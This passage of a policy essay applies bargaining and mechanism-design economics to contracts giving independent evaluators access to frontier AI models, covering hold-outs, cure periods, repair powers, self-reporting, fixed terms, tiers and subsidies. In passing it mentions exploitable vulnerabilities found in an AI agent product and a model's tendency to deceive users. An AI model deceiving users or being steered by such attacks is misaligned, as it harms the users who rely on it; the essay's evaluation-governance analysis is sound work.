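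For example, suppose 100 owners have independent costs, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10,000, and everyone knows the review is worth $700,000 to the evaluator. The costs will almost certainly total about $500,000, so the deal is worthwhile in practically every case. But with costs distributed this way, the evaluator must pay the owners at least twice their costs, on average, to keep them honest. It can therefore afford only the deals in which total costs average $350,000 or less, and totals that low occur less than once in a million negotiations.

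Few access deals involve 100 owners, but the same arithmetic applies to approvals within a company. If a review needs approval from ten teams, such as legal, security and research, and each independently has a 95% chance of approving it, the review has only about a 60% chance of going ahead. A developer can avoid this by giving one executive the final decision.

#### When a missing owner matters less

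Hold-out weakens if the evaluator can replace an owner who refuses. Kominers and Weyl find that the kind of competition matters. Suppose an evaluator needs five separate pieces of evidence, ten owners are available, and each has an 80% chance of consenting.

- If each piece is available from either of two owners, the evaluator succeeds 82% of the time.
- If it needs all five owners from one of two fixed groups, it succeeds 55% of the time.
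- With only five owners and no alternatives, it succeeds 33% of the time.

In large markets, success is almost certain when each piece has alternatives. Choosing among complete groups almost certainly fails if the number of groups grows only in proportion to their size. An evaluator should therefore define its evidence so that it can replace each item separately, for instance by accepting either a log or an interview as proof that a safeguard was running.

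METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal models. This joint review was of the less fragile kind, because a report on three companies would still have been valuable, so no single company could have stopped it by refusing. A project that needed all four, such as tracing an attack through each company's systems, would have been much easier to block. If each company had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, at least three would agree 95% of the time, but all four would agree only 66% of the time.

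In *Concordance among Holdouts* (2010), Kominers and Weyl propose dividing the profit from a sale into shares that nobody can influence by haggling. The owners can reject a deal together, but no single owner can block it. Kominers and Weyl accept that this involves some coercion, and they keep the collective veto because a buyer that could override all the owners might choose the deals that hurt them most. Developers in a joint review could voluntarily adopt a similar rule by agreeing in advance that a majority decides disputed terms. A company with unusually sensitive secrets would probably not join.

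### A cure period or a power to require fixes

Even when a developer controls both access and repairs, the contract has to specify how much the developer must repair. A developer that knows its model is flawed may welcome a chance to fix it before publication but refuse a contract that lets someone else order the repairs.

The earlier disclosure example can show both effects. There, a developer earned the quality that readers expected of its model (*q*, anywhere from 0 to 1), a review cost 0.1, and the worst 20% of developers refused. The extended version, which is an illustration and not a published model, adds these assumptions:

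1. The developer knows how flawed its model is overall but needs the review to locate the flaws, so it cannot repair them without one.
2. The flaws amount to 1 − *q*. Half of them are easy, and repairing all the easy ones costs 0.2(1 − *q*). Repairing the difficult half costs another 1.0(1 − *q*).
3. Repairs work, the evaluator confirms them, and the published report gives the model's quality after the repairs.

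Under a cure period, the developer chooses what to repair before publication. Fixing the easy half raises quality by 0.5(1 − *q*) at a cost of only 0.2(1 − *q*), so it does that. The difficult half would cost twice as much as it added to the developer's reputation, so it leaves those flaws alone. A developer that agrees to the review ends up with

*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) − 0.1 − 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.2 + 0.7*q*.

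If all developers below some quality *t* refused, readers would assign them their average quality, *t*/2. But 0.2 + 0.7*t* is greater than *t*/2 for every possible *t*, so the best developer in any such group would rather agree, and refusals fall from 20% to zero. Even a developer with the worst possible model gets 0.2 by agreeing and nothing by refusing.

Under a power to require full repair, the developer has to fix everything at a total cost of 1.2(1 − *q*). Its model then has a quality of 1, and the developer is left with

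1 − 0.1 − 1.2(1 − *q*) = 1.2*q* − 0.3.

The indifferent developer satisfies 1.2*t* − 0.3 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 3/7. About 43% of developers now refuse, more than twice as many as would refuse a contract with no repair terms.

The stronger right also repairs fewer flaws. The cure period fixes half of all flaws, because everyone takes part. The power to require full repair fixes every flaw in the models it reaches, but those models have only a third of all flaws, because the most flawed models stay out of the review.

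A limited power to require repairs would do better than either. If the evaluator could require a developer to fix 70% of a model's flaws, starting with the cheapest, and the difficult flaws all cost the same to fix, the repairs would cost 0.6(1 − *q*). A developer that agreed would be left with 0.9*q*, so no developer would gain by refusing, and 70% of all flaws would be fixed. Any stricter requirement would make some developers refuse, and the flaws in their models would outnumber the additional flaws fixed in the others.

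| Contract | Developer's payoff if it agrees | Refusals | Share of all flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review without repairs | *q* − 0.1 | 20% | 0% |
| Cure period | 0.2 + 0.7*q* | 0% | 50% |
| Power to require 70% of repairs | 0.9*q* | 0% | 70% |
| Power to require all repairs | 1.2*q* − 0.3 | 43% | 33% |

These percentages depend on the assumed costs. If full repair cost *r*(1 − *q*), with *r* at least 0.9, the share of refusals would be

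(*r* − 0.9)/(*r* − 0.5).

At *r* = 1, a developer gains as much in reputation from each repair as it spends, and refusals stay at 20%. At 0.9 or below, no developer refuses, because the reputation gained from repairs covers the cost of both the repairs and the review. A power to require fixes therefore discourages developers only when it extends to expensive repairs. If a repair also prevents incidents that would cost the developer money, the saving lowers *r*.

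Some problems clearly take little work to fix. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI announcement, reports that a US government evaluator found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for its users. An attack that exploited them worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A tendency to deceive users is probably far harder to remove, and nobody may know in advance whether retraining will work. A contract could let the evaluator insist on a fix for the first kind of problem and require only a written response from the developer to the second.

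#### Whether readers believe the repairs

The cure period eliminates refusals partly because the evaluator confirms the repairs. Readers may credit less of the claimed improvement if they have only the developer's word for it, as with the patches that OpenAI reported after METR and Redwood's summer exercise. If readers credit a share *s* of the claimed improvement, the developer gains (0.5*s* − 0.2)(1 − *q*) from fixing the easy half.

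If readers credit less than 40% of the improvement, repairing is not worthwhile for the developer, and refusals return to 20%. If they credit 50%, about 11% of developers refuse, and refusals disappear only at 60% or more. A right to retest makes the cure period more attractive to the developer, which may be the easiest argument for an evaluator to make when asking for that right. The evaluator would need to schedule the retest before publication and keep some staff free for it.

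#### What an evaluator might do with the power

An evaluator that can order repairs without paying for them has little reason to consider their cost. It might demand a $300,000 change that it values at $50,000, or use the threat of such a demand to get more access. The developer could offer it something to drop the demand, but the two would then be bargaining again with the same private information as before. This is one argument for the proposal by Charnock and colleagues to leave the power to order repairs with others. The contract could also cap the total cost of required repairs or let an independent engineer decide which are reasonable.

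Without such a limit, a developer deciding whether to sign has to consider the worst demand it might face. A vague duty to "address" findings may deter a cautious developer while giving the evaluator little it could enforce.

### How long a cure period should last

Software security has used cure periods for decades. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, analyse how long a vendor should get to release a patch before the flaw becomes public. In their model, a planner acting in the public interest sets this period, and its length affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is.

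A simpler calculation shows why a deadline can help. Suppose a flaw causes $10,000 of harm a day until the developer repairs it, and the developer bears a quarter of that. Faster repairs are more expensive: a repair in *T* days costs $9 million divided by *T*. The developer's own costs are lowest if it takes 60 days, when the repair costs $150,000 and its share of the harm comes to another $150,000. For everyone together, 30 days would be best:

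| Days until repair | Cost of the repair | Harm to everyone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $600,000 | $150,000 | $750,000 |
| 30 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 60 | $150,000 | $600,000 | $750,000 |

A 30-day cure period can close this gap, but only if publication raises the developer's cost of leaving the flaw unrepaired from $2,500 a day to at least about $10,000. That is how much the developer saves at day 30 by putting the repair off one more day. If the developer can redact the finding, or the contract forbids publishing it, the cost stays at $2,500 a day and the developer still takes 60 days.

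A shorter deadline does not always make the developer fix a flaw sooner. If publication raises the developer's daily cost to exactly $10,000, the developer still finishes on day 30 under a 15-day deadline, and attackers could read about the unfixed flaw for the 15 days in between.

The comparison with software has limits. A software company often has to wait for its customers to install a patch, while a developer that runs its model on its own servers can protect all users at once, which favours a shorter cure period. But a flaw in a model's behaviour may need new training, and a hurried change might suppress the behaviour in the evaluator's tests without removing its cause. The software model also assumes that the period is set by a planner who wants to reduce harm to society, whereas in an evaluation contract the developer has to agree to it and would rather have the 60 days.

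### Rewarding developers that report their own flaws

A cure period starts when the evaluator finds a flaw, but the developer may already have known about it. In a similar situation, environmental law treats companies more leniently if they report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell describe two benefits of this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*: the authorities save the effort of detecting those violations, and the companies face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, adds that self-reporting leads to more cleanup, because a company that stays silent cleans up only if the authorities catch it.

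Suppose an evaluator finds 40% of the flaws that the developer already knows about, and each one it finds and publishes costs the developer $500,000, including the repair. Concealing a flaw then costs the developer $200,000 on average. Reporting it at the start might cost $120,000 for the repair and $50,000 in lost reputation, or $170,000 in total. The developer does better by reporting, and the flaw is certain to be repaired rather than having a 40% chance of repair. The evaluator can also spend the time it saves looking for flaws that neither side has noticed.

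The contract has to make it credible that the evaluator will treat reported flaws more leniently than concealed ones. The evaluator might promise a full cure period and a short, neutral description for any flaw the developer reports in the first week, and earlier publication for flaws that the developer's own records show it had concealed. The evaluator needs access to those records to tell which flaws were concealed. If it punished all unreported flaws equally, including those the developer had not known about, the developer would have a reason to refuse the review or to stop looking for flaws beforehand.

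Whether leniency works also depends on the evaluator's skill. If the evaluator would find only 20% of the flaws the developer knows about, concealment costs $100,000 on average, and the developer in the example keeps quiet. A regulator can respond to a low chance of detection by raising the fine, but an evaluator can't impose fines, so it has to improve its chances of finding the flaw or make reporting cheaper for the developer.

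## Fixed terms, graded access and outside funding

Better access contracts are possible without a new law or a long series of releases. A standards body could publish fixed terms, a developer could offer tiers of access, and a foundation or government could pay the missing subsidy. A fourth option, bringing in more evaluators or developers, suits access to AI models less well. The economists cited here do not write about such access, so the applications are inferences. They assume private values unless otherwise stated.

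### Fixed terms

In the uniform example, where cost and value can each be anything from 0 to $400,000, the double auction captures 84% of the efficient gain, but only if each party correctly guesses how the other will bid. If the evaluator always offers about $10,000 less than in the equilibrium and the developer always asks about $10,000 more, the auction does no better than a fixed price of $200,000.

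A fixed price requires no such guesses. The price is set in advance, and the trade happens only if both parties accept. Each party compares the price with its own figure, and answering honestly is its dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever it believes about the other side. Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, show that posted prices of this kind are essentially the only arrangements that give both traders a dominant strategy. The result assumes that neither party can end up worse off and that no money comes from or goes to a third party.

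If either party's report could affect the price, the developer would choose whichever report raised it most, and the evaluator would choose whichever lowered it most. Because the evaluator pays exactly what the developer receives, the price can't depend on either report and has to be set from outside.

McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, gives a formula for the expected gain at a price *p*. With *F* and *G* again standing for the probabilities that the cost and the value are at most a given amount, it is

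*F*(*p*) ∫ [1 − *G*(*t*)] d*t* + [1 − *G*(*p*)] ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*.

The first integral, from *p* to the highest possible value, is the evaluator's share of the gain, and the second, from the lowest possible cost to *p*, is the developer's. In the uniform example, they sum to *p*(1 − *p*)/2. At a price of 1/2 this is 1/8, or 75% of the efficient gain of 1/6. A price of $120,000 achieves only 63% of the efficient gain, and $80,000 only 48%.

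But whoever sets the price does not need to know much. McAfee proves that a fixed price captures a share of the efficient gain at least as large as the smaller of the two acceptance rates. If 70% of developers and 60% of evaluators would accept a price, it captures at least 60% of the gain, regardless of how their valuations are otherwise distributed.

#### Standard terms as the price of access

Evaluators rarely pay developers, so the price of access consists mostly of other terms, such as how much the developer may redact and how long it has to fix a flaw. A standard contract that neither side can change would work much like a posted price:

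1. A body that neither side controls publishes a complete contract, including the scope, staff interviews, redaction rules, cure period and any fee.
2. Each party says whether it would sign.
3. If both agree, the contract takes effect as written. If either refuses, there is no deal for that release.

The contract can let the parties choose how much access to trade. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the earlier result to trades in many goods. An outsider sets a basic bundle and its price, each party says how many bundles it wants, and they trade the smaller number. At $50,000 a week, for example, an evaluator might want five weeks of access and the developer only three, so they would sign for three. Neither party gains by misstating the number it wants, since a lower number can only lose it weeks it would have liked and a higher one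 can only add weeks it does not want. This requires that each additional week is worth less to the evaluator than the one before and costs the developer more.

Larger bundles must contain more of everything in the same proportions. A standard contract could therefore offer two, four or six weeks of access, but letting the parties swap staff interviews for logs would give them a reason to misstate what they want.

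The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard is the closest existing candidate for fixed terms, but it sets only minimum conditions and leaves much of the contract to bargaining. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) noted that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report. Without uniform rules, evaluators face "a lopsided power dynamic", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

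Fixed terms would not solve this problem if the developer wrote them, because it would choose them as a monopolist chooses a price. A government is one outside body that could write them instead. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September, one on standards for organisations that employ evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit. The laws mainly concern who evaluates, but a registry could also publish a template contract.

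Like the double auction, fixed terms stop working if a refusal leads to private talks. A developer with a cost of $150,000 would then refuse even a price of $200,000, hoping for a better offer. The body that publishes the terms therefore has to let some good deals fail.

Letting some money leave the deal as a surplus could recover part of the loss. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a procedure that allows such a surplus and yields higher expected gains than any posted price. The surplus could go to a fund for other evaluations. Returning it to the two parties could give them a reason to misreport again.

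### Graded access

Fixed terms are the same for all evaluators, although some are much more likely to leak than others. A developer cannot see how careful an evaluator is, but it can offer a choice that careful and careless evaluators would make differently. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) describes a similar mechanism, in which able workers signal their ability through education because studying is easier for them than for less able workers.

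Suppose a developer offers two tiers of access, and the upper tier is worth 12 units more to any evaluator than the lower one, where one unit is $10,000. To get the upper tier, an evaluator must meet *r* security requirements, such as using dedicated devices, keeping access logs and running nothing on personal servers. Each requirement costs a careful evaluator 2 units, because its existing practices are similar, and a careless evaluator 5 units.

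1. The developer publishes the two tiers and the requirements.
2. Each evaluator chooses a tier.
3. The developer checks that those in the upper tier meet the requirements.

A careless evaluator stays in the lower tier if 5*r* is more than 12, which means *r* must be above 2.4. A careful one enters the upper tier if 2*r* is less than 12, which means *r* must be below 6. Three, four or five requirements therefore separate the two. Three is the best choice if the requirements serve only to sort evaluators, because a careful evaluator then has a net benefit of 6, compared with 2 if there are five.

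To set the number, the developer has to know roughly what the upper tier is worth and what compliance costs each kind of evaluator. It also has to choose requirements that are harder for careless evaluators to meet. A deposit that evaluators lose after a leak would separate careful evaluators from careless ones, because careless evaluators expect to lose it more often. An entry fee would not, because both would pay the same amount. If a careful evaluator has a 2% chance of leaking and a careless one 20%, the deposit has to be between $600,000 and $6 million, and few nonprofits could put up even the lower amount.

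The menu no longer separates careful evaluators from careless ones if the careless ones have more to gain from the upper tier. A careless evaluator that could use the developer's secrets in other work might value that tier at 40 instead of 12. Keeping it out would then take more than eight requirements, but careful evaluators stop choosing the upper tier at six. With seven requirements, the upper tier would contain only the evaluators the developer least wanted there.

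An evaluator also has to know how secure it is. METR had not noticed the gap in its security before attackers stole its API key, and an evaluator in that position would choose the upper tier in good faith. The developer can also misjudge an evaluator by its costs, since a small but careful organisation may find each requirement expensive only because it has to buy the equipment.

#### Whether Anthropic's tiers sort evaluators

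So far, Anthropic has decided which of its three tiers each evaluator belongs in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it asks evaluators for expertise in assessing frontier models and for independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Anthropic judges whether they qualify. Nothing public suggests that an evaluator could claim the third tier by meeting a published list of requirements.

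Some of METR's terms resemble a security requirement. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that agreements bind METR's embedded team and keep it separate from its colleagues. That separation would be a drawback for an organisation that wanted to spread what it learned. But METR's acceptance is not evidence that the terms screen out careless evaluators, because no careless evaluator is known to have turned down the same offer.

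Assigning tiers has an advantage over offering a menu when the developer has already seen an evaluator's work. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and Anthropic probably learned more about METR from those reviews than it would have from METR's choice of a tier. But the hope of promotion to a tier with better access gives evaluators a reason to avoid harsh reports, and those in the first tier, such as SecureBio, already have one because they need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing the criteria for promotion and excluding the content of an evaluator's findings from the decision.

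### Outside funding

Neither fixed terms nor tiers can secure every worthwhile deal. Securing them all in the uniform example would take a subsidy of about $67,000 per negotiation, which a foundation or public body could supply. The fund would collect both parties' reports and, whenever the reported value was at least the reported cost, pay the difference. It would need estimates of likely costs and values only to plan its budget. A party acting alone does best by reporting truthfully.

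Hagen and Hernando-Veciana warn, however, that the two sides can coordinate their reports to extract larger subsidies. If access is worth $300,000 to the evaluator and costs the developer $200,000, honest reports draw $100,000 from the fund. But the evaluator could claim a value of $400,000 and the developer a cost of zero. The evaluator would then pay nothing and the developer would receive $400,000, all from the fund. Both sides would gain without any secret payment between them. They could do the same even if access cost more than it was worth.

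A fund that filled whatever gap the parties reported would be even easier to exploit, because the developer could do it alone. In the same example, the developer could claim a cost of $350,000 and collect $50,000 for a deal that needed no subsidy.

#### A fixed contribution to each deal

Paying the same amount towards every deal is safer. The evaluator might pay $150,000 and the developer receive $250,000, with the fund adding $100,000, regardless of what either party reports. Hagen and Hernando-Veciana find that such fixed prices, which may differ between buyer and seller, also withstand coordinated reports.

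| Rule in the uniform example | Negotiations that end in a deal | Fund's cost per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of $200,000, no fund | 25% | 0 |
| Best contract without a subsidy | 28% | 0 |
| Fixed prices with $100,000 from the fund | 39% | $39,000 |
| Every worthwhile deal | 50% | $67,000 |

Each deal beyond those made at a fixed price with no fund costs the fund about $278,000 with the fixed contribution and $267,000 under the fully efficient rule. Protection against false reports therefore adds only about $11,000 per additional deal. About 8% of the deals with a fixed contribution cost the developer more than they are worth to the evaluator, although the public benefit may still justify them. A fund that cares only about the public should ask whether one more review is worth roughly $278,000 to everyone other than the developer and evaluator.

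Side payments remain a danger. A developer whose cost is $50,000 could secretly pay $180,000 to an evaluator that has no use for access. The evaluator would make $30,000 after paying its $150,000, and the developer would make $20,000. A fund would have to ban such payments and check that real work took place.

#### Who should receive the money

Donors normally support evaluators, but a grant to an evaluator does not cover the costs of a developer that finds access too expensive. If evaluators do not pay for access, the grant lets them accept more invitations but does not lead developers to offer more. To change a developer's decision, a fund would have to cover some of the developer's costs, for instance by paying for secure rooms or insuring it against leaks. Charities may reasonably dislike giving money to some of the world's most valuable companies. The subsidy may also be too large, because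 it grows with the costs and values involved. If these ranged up to $40 million instead of $400,000, the efficient rule would require a subsidy of $6.7 million per negotiation.

No pooled funding exists yet. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in their partnership over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition that evaluators do no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.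 METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a single body for accreditation and funding. That body could also publish standard terms, which would give it the information needed to set a fixed contribution. But developers would be tempted to influence it, since winning it over would affect every evaluator at once.

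Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members have close ties to the industry and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that has financed much work on AI risk. He cites Guidelight, a member whose chief executive previously worked for OpenAI and for a philanthropic organisation. These ties mean that refusing a developer's money is not enough to make an evaluator independent. They do not show that any finding was wrong, and donors worried about catastrophe may well prefer harsh reports to lenient ones. A fund with several unrelated donors, none of whom could choose the evaluator for a particular review, would answer part of the objection.

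### More evaluators and developers

Adding participants can reduce the power of private information without a subsidy. McAfee (1992), in *A dominant strategy double auction*, describes a market in which every buyer and seller does best by bidding honestly. If it worked for access, it would run as follows:

1. Each evaluator submits an offer and each developer an asking price.
2. The organiser pairs the highest offer with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, until an asking price exceeds the offer.
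3. It averages the two figures in that first failed pair. If the last successful pair would both accept the average, all successful pairs trade at that price.
4. Otherwise it cancels the last successful pair's trade. The remaining evaluators pay that pair's offer, and the remaining developers receive its asking price.

If three evaluators offer $90,000, $70,000 and $30,000 and three developers ask for $20,000, $40,000 and $45,000, the first two pairs could trade. The third pair's offer and asking price average $37,500, which is less than the second developer's asking price, so the organiser cancels the second trade. The first evaluator pays $70,000 and the first developer receives $40,000. The remaining $30,000 goes to neither of them. Together, the traders gain $40,000 out of a possible $100,000.

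Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, note that the leftover money is sometimes almost all of the gain, and propose a version of the auction that leaves none. Neither version suits a market as small as the one for access to advanced AI models.

#### When several evaluators can share access

McAfee's auction also assumes that each seller has one unit to sell, whereas a developer can admit several evaluators to the same system. Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2017) extend the auction to traders with many units, provided each additional unit is worth less to its owner. Their version still needs a large market to come close to efficiency. It also does not allow for the value of access to one evaluator depending on who else gets in, as is likely when two teams are looking for the same flaws.

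Suppose a model has one serious flaw and finding it is worth $500,000. A thorough team with an 80% chance of finding it contributes $400,000 on average. A second, equally thorough team working independently adds only $80,000, because it helps only in the 20% of cases where the first team fails. If a leak would cost $5 million and each team has a 2% chance of causing one, each team adds an expected cost of about $100,000. The second team is therefore not worth admitting unless it looks for different problems. A developer would also find it harder to trace a leak if five teams had access instead of one, which would give each team less reason to be careful.

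Competition may work better if developers compete for evaluators rather than the reverse. Several evaluators can share a model, but each evaluator's staff time is limited. Developers that want a respected evaluator's name on a report could compete for its time by offering broader access or fewer redactions. That would favour the best-known evaluators and do little for new ones.

#### Checking one report against another

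Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, describe another advantage of having several bidders. If bidders know something about each other, a seller can use one bidder's report to test another's.

Suppose two evaluators want access to a model, and the developer can admit both. Access is equally likely to be worth $300,000 or $100,000 to each, and their values match 80% of the time because a model that interests one usually interests the other. The developer charges each evaluator the value it reports. An evaluator that values access at $300,000 could save $200,000 by reporting $100,000, so the developer attaches a bet to every report of $100,000. The evaluator wins about $67,000 if the other also reports $100,000 and pays about $267,000 if the other reports $300,000.

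An evaluator that honestly reports a low value for access breaks even on the bet, since it wins four times out of five. One that reports a low value but has a high one loses four times out of five, and its average loss of $200,000 cancels what it saved by lying. A slightly larger bet makes lying unprofitable, so the developer can charge each evaluator the full amount that access is worth to it.

The size of the bet is the main practical problem. An honest evaluator that values access at $100,000 has a one in five chance of owing $267,000 on top of the fee. The bet grows quickly as the correlation weakens. If the two values matched only 55% of the time, the evaluator would have to risk losing $1.1 million for a chance to win $900,000. *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) credits an earlier paper with showing that full extraction fails if bidders have limited liability or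 are risk-averse. Both conditions apply to nonprofit evaluators.

Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, question how general the result is. The bet works because evaluators with different values also expect different reports from the other evaluator. But if an evaluator has a high value only because some of its staff happen to be free, it may expect the same report from the other as a low-value evaluator would, and then no bet can separate the high-value evaluator from the low-value one.

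The second evaluator must also know enough about the model to write an informative report, so the developer has to show its secrets to more people. The two evaluators could agree in advance to report low values, so that each paid $100,000 and won $67,000 back. Evaluators in a small field can easily talk to each other. Bak-Coleman mentions, for example, a METR board member who was once a founding adviser to Transluce. A developer could still ask two evaluators separately how much time and access a review needs, and have them explain any large difference, without tying payment to their answers.

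## Contracts signed in advance and legal rights of access

In most of the examples so far, each party knew its own figure before deciding whether to sign, and the model stayed closed unless they agreed. Both conditions make the participation constraint hard to satisfy, but the parties can sign before they learn their figures, or a law can change the default, meaning what each party may do without an agreement. The economists cited do not discuss access to AI models, so the applications here are inferences and assume private values.

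### Signing before the costs are known

Suppose a developer and an evaluator sign a contract before the next model's training begins, when neither knows what a review will cost or be worth. Each will accept a contract that benefits it on average, even if the contract sometimes leaves it worse off. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, 1979) describes a suitable contract. Economists call it the expected-externality mechanism, because each party pays for the average effect that its reported cost or value has on the other party.

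In the uniform example, where *v* and *c* can each be anything from 0 to 1 and one unit is $400,000, it works as follows:

1. Both parties sign, and neither may leave afterwards.
2. Each party learns its own figure and reports it.
3. The developer grants access if the reported *v* is at least the reported *c*.
4. The evaluator pays the developer *v*²/2. Reporting *v* leads to access whenever the cost is below *v*, so this is the average cost that the report imposes on the developer.
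5. The developer pays the evaluator *c*²/2. Reporting *c* blocks access whenever the value is below *c*, so this is the average value that the report takes from the evaluator.
6. The evaluator also pays a flat 1/4, which gives both parties the same average gain.

An evaluator whose true value is *v* and who reports *x* gets access with probability *x*. Leaving out payments its report cannot affect, its expected payoff is *vx* − *x*²/2, which is highest when *x* equals *v*. A developer that reports *y* expects to bear a cost of *c*(1 − *y*) and to pay *y*²/2, a total that is lowest when *y* equals *c*. Each party therefore does best by reporting honestly if it expects the other to do the same, and access goes ahead exactly when it is worthwhile.

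Each party pays its charge to the other, so the budget balances. Receiving this money does not distort a party's report, because the party cannot influence the amount. Together the parties gain 1/6 on average, the efficient amount, and each gets 1/12, or about $33,000 per negotiation.

Either the evaluator or the developer can lose from a single negotiation. If access is worth $100,000 to the evaluator and costs the developer $200,000, the evaluator pays a net $62,500 and gets no access. If access is worth $400,000 and costs $400,000, the developer must grant it and receives only $100,000.

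#### If a party can leave

Once the evaluator knows *v*, it expects a gain of *v*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if access is worth less than about $163,000 to it. The developer expects a gain of (1 − *c*)²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if its cost is above about $237,000. About 41% of evaluators and 41% of developers would therefore rather leave. If the contract lets them leave, the participation constraint applies again, and so does Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility result.

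The worst-off types expect to lose 1/12, or about $33,000, so a slightly larger exit fee would keep everyone in the contract until they had reported. A much larger penalty could be needed to make the developer provide access to the model afterwards, because a developer with a cost of $400,000 may lose $300,000 by providing it. The evaluator's largest possible loss is $100,000, which is still a lot for a small nonprofit to risk.

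Signing early also helps only with information that neither party has yet. A developer already knows roughly how much it fears leaks, and an evaluator knows how skilled its staff are. Before training, they may not know how sensitive the new model will be, how busy the staff will be before its release, or how much its abilities will interest the evaluator. They must also agree on how likely each outcome is, although the developer knows more about its own research plans.

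#### Public pledges as advance contracts

The access pledges of September 2026 were like advance contracts in that Amodei and Altman made them before their companies had settled the terms. But the pledges did not specify which models or documents evaluators would see, so it was hard to prove that a particular refusal broke a promise, and OpenAI risked only its reputation when it signed narrower agreements in November.

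A firmer pledge would name the models, the scope of the review and the notice the evaluator must give. The developer could also leave a deposit with a third party, who would pay it into a fund for other evaluations if the developer refused access.

### Changing what happens without an agreement

By default, the developer can keep its model closed. Research on partnerships suggests that bargaining would work better if neither side started with full control. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987), in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently*, study partners who jointly own something that only one of them will keep, such as a divorcing couple with a house. Each partner privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them, and these values are drawn independently from the same distribution. A voluntary, budget-balanced procedure that gives the asset to whoever values it most always exists if the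 partners own equal shares, but never if one partner owns everything.

Equal shares help because a partner does not know in advance whether it will buy or sell. A seller gains by overstating the asset's value and a buyer by understating it, so a partner that could be either has less reason to misstate it.

#### A random right of inspection

In an access deal, the asset is the right to decide whether the review takes place. The evaluator values it at *v* because it wants the review, and the developer values it at *c* because it wants to avoid the cost. Suppose a law uses a lottery to let the evaluator inspect each release with probability *r*, and the parties may agree on something else before the draw. If they do not, the evaluator's expected payoff is *rv* and the developer's is −*rc*.

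Any efficient contract that keeps both parties honest gives the evaluator an expected payoff of *v*²/2 + *a* and the developer (1 − *c*)²/2 + *b*. The designer can choose only the constants *a* and *b*. In the uniform example, *v*²/2, (1 − *c*)²/2 and the total gain each average 1/6, so *a* + *b* must equal −1/6.

The evaluator's gain over the default is *v*²/2 − *rv* + *a*. This is lowest when *v* = *r*, where it equals *a* − *r*²/2. The developer's gain is (1 − *c*)²/2 + *rc* + *b*, which is lowest when *c* = 1 − *r*, where it equals *b* + *r* − *r*²/2. The constants can make both of these at least zero only if their sum is at least zero:

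*r* − *r*² − 1/6 ≥ 0, or equivalently *r*² + (1 − *r*)² ≤ 2/3.

Efficient renegotiation is therefore possible when *r* is between about 0.21 and 0.79. Cramton and colleagues likewise find that with two partners and uniform values, efficiency requires that neither own more than 79%. Outside that range, efficient renegotiation needs a subsidy of 1/6 − *r*(1 − *r*).

| Evaluator's chance of inspection without an agreement | Subsidy needed per negotiation |
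|---|---|
| 0 | $67,000 |
| 10% | $31,000 |
| 21% to 79% | None |
| 90% | $31,000 |
| 100% | $67,000 |

A right of access that applies only with some probability can work better than no right or a guaranteed one. An evaluator with a guaranteed right has as much reason to exaggerate the value of a review as a developer with full control has to exaggerate its cost.

#### How the parties would bargain

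When the evaluator has an even chance of inspection, Cramton and colleagues' procedure has each party submit a sealed bid. The higher bidder decides whether the evaluator gets access and pays the other party the difference between the bids. In the uniform example, the evaluator bids *v*²/2 and the developer bids *c*²/2. If access is worth $300,000 to the evaluator and costs the developer $200,000, the bids are $112,500 and $50,000, so the evaluator gets access and pays $62,500. An evaluator with a value of $200,000 or a developer with a cost of $200,000 gains the least from bidding, but still expects to be about $17,000 better off than if it waited for the lottery.

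Whoever writes the rules does not need to know how likely each value and cost is if the chances are even; otherwise, the procedure also needs side payments that depend on those probabilities. Many partnership agreements use a different procedure, in which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price. This is not fully efficient because the first partner generally does not name its true value.

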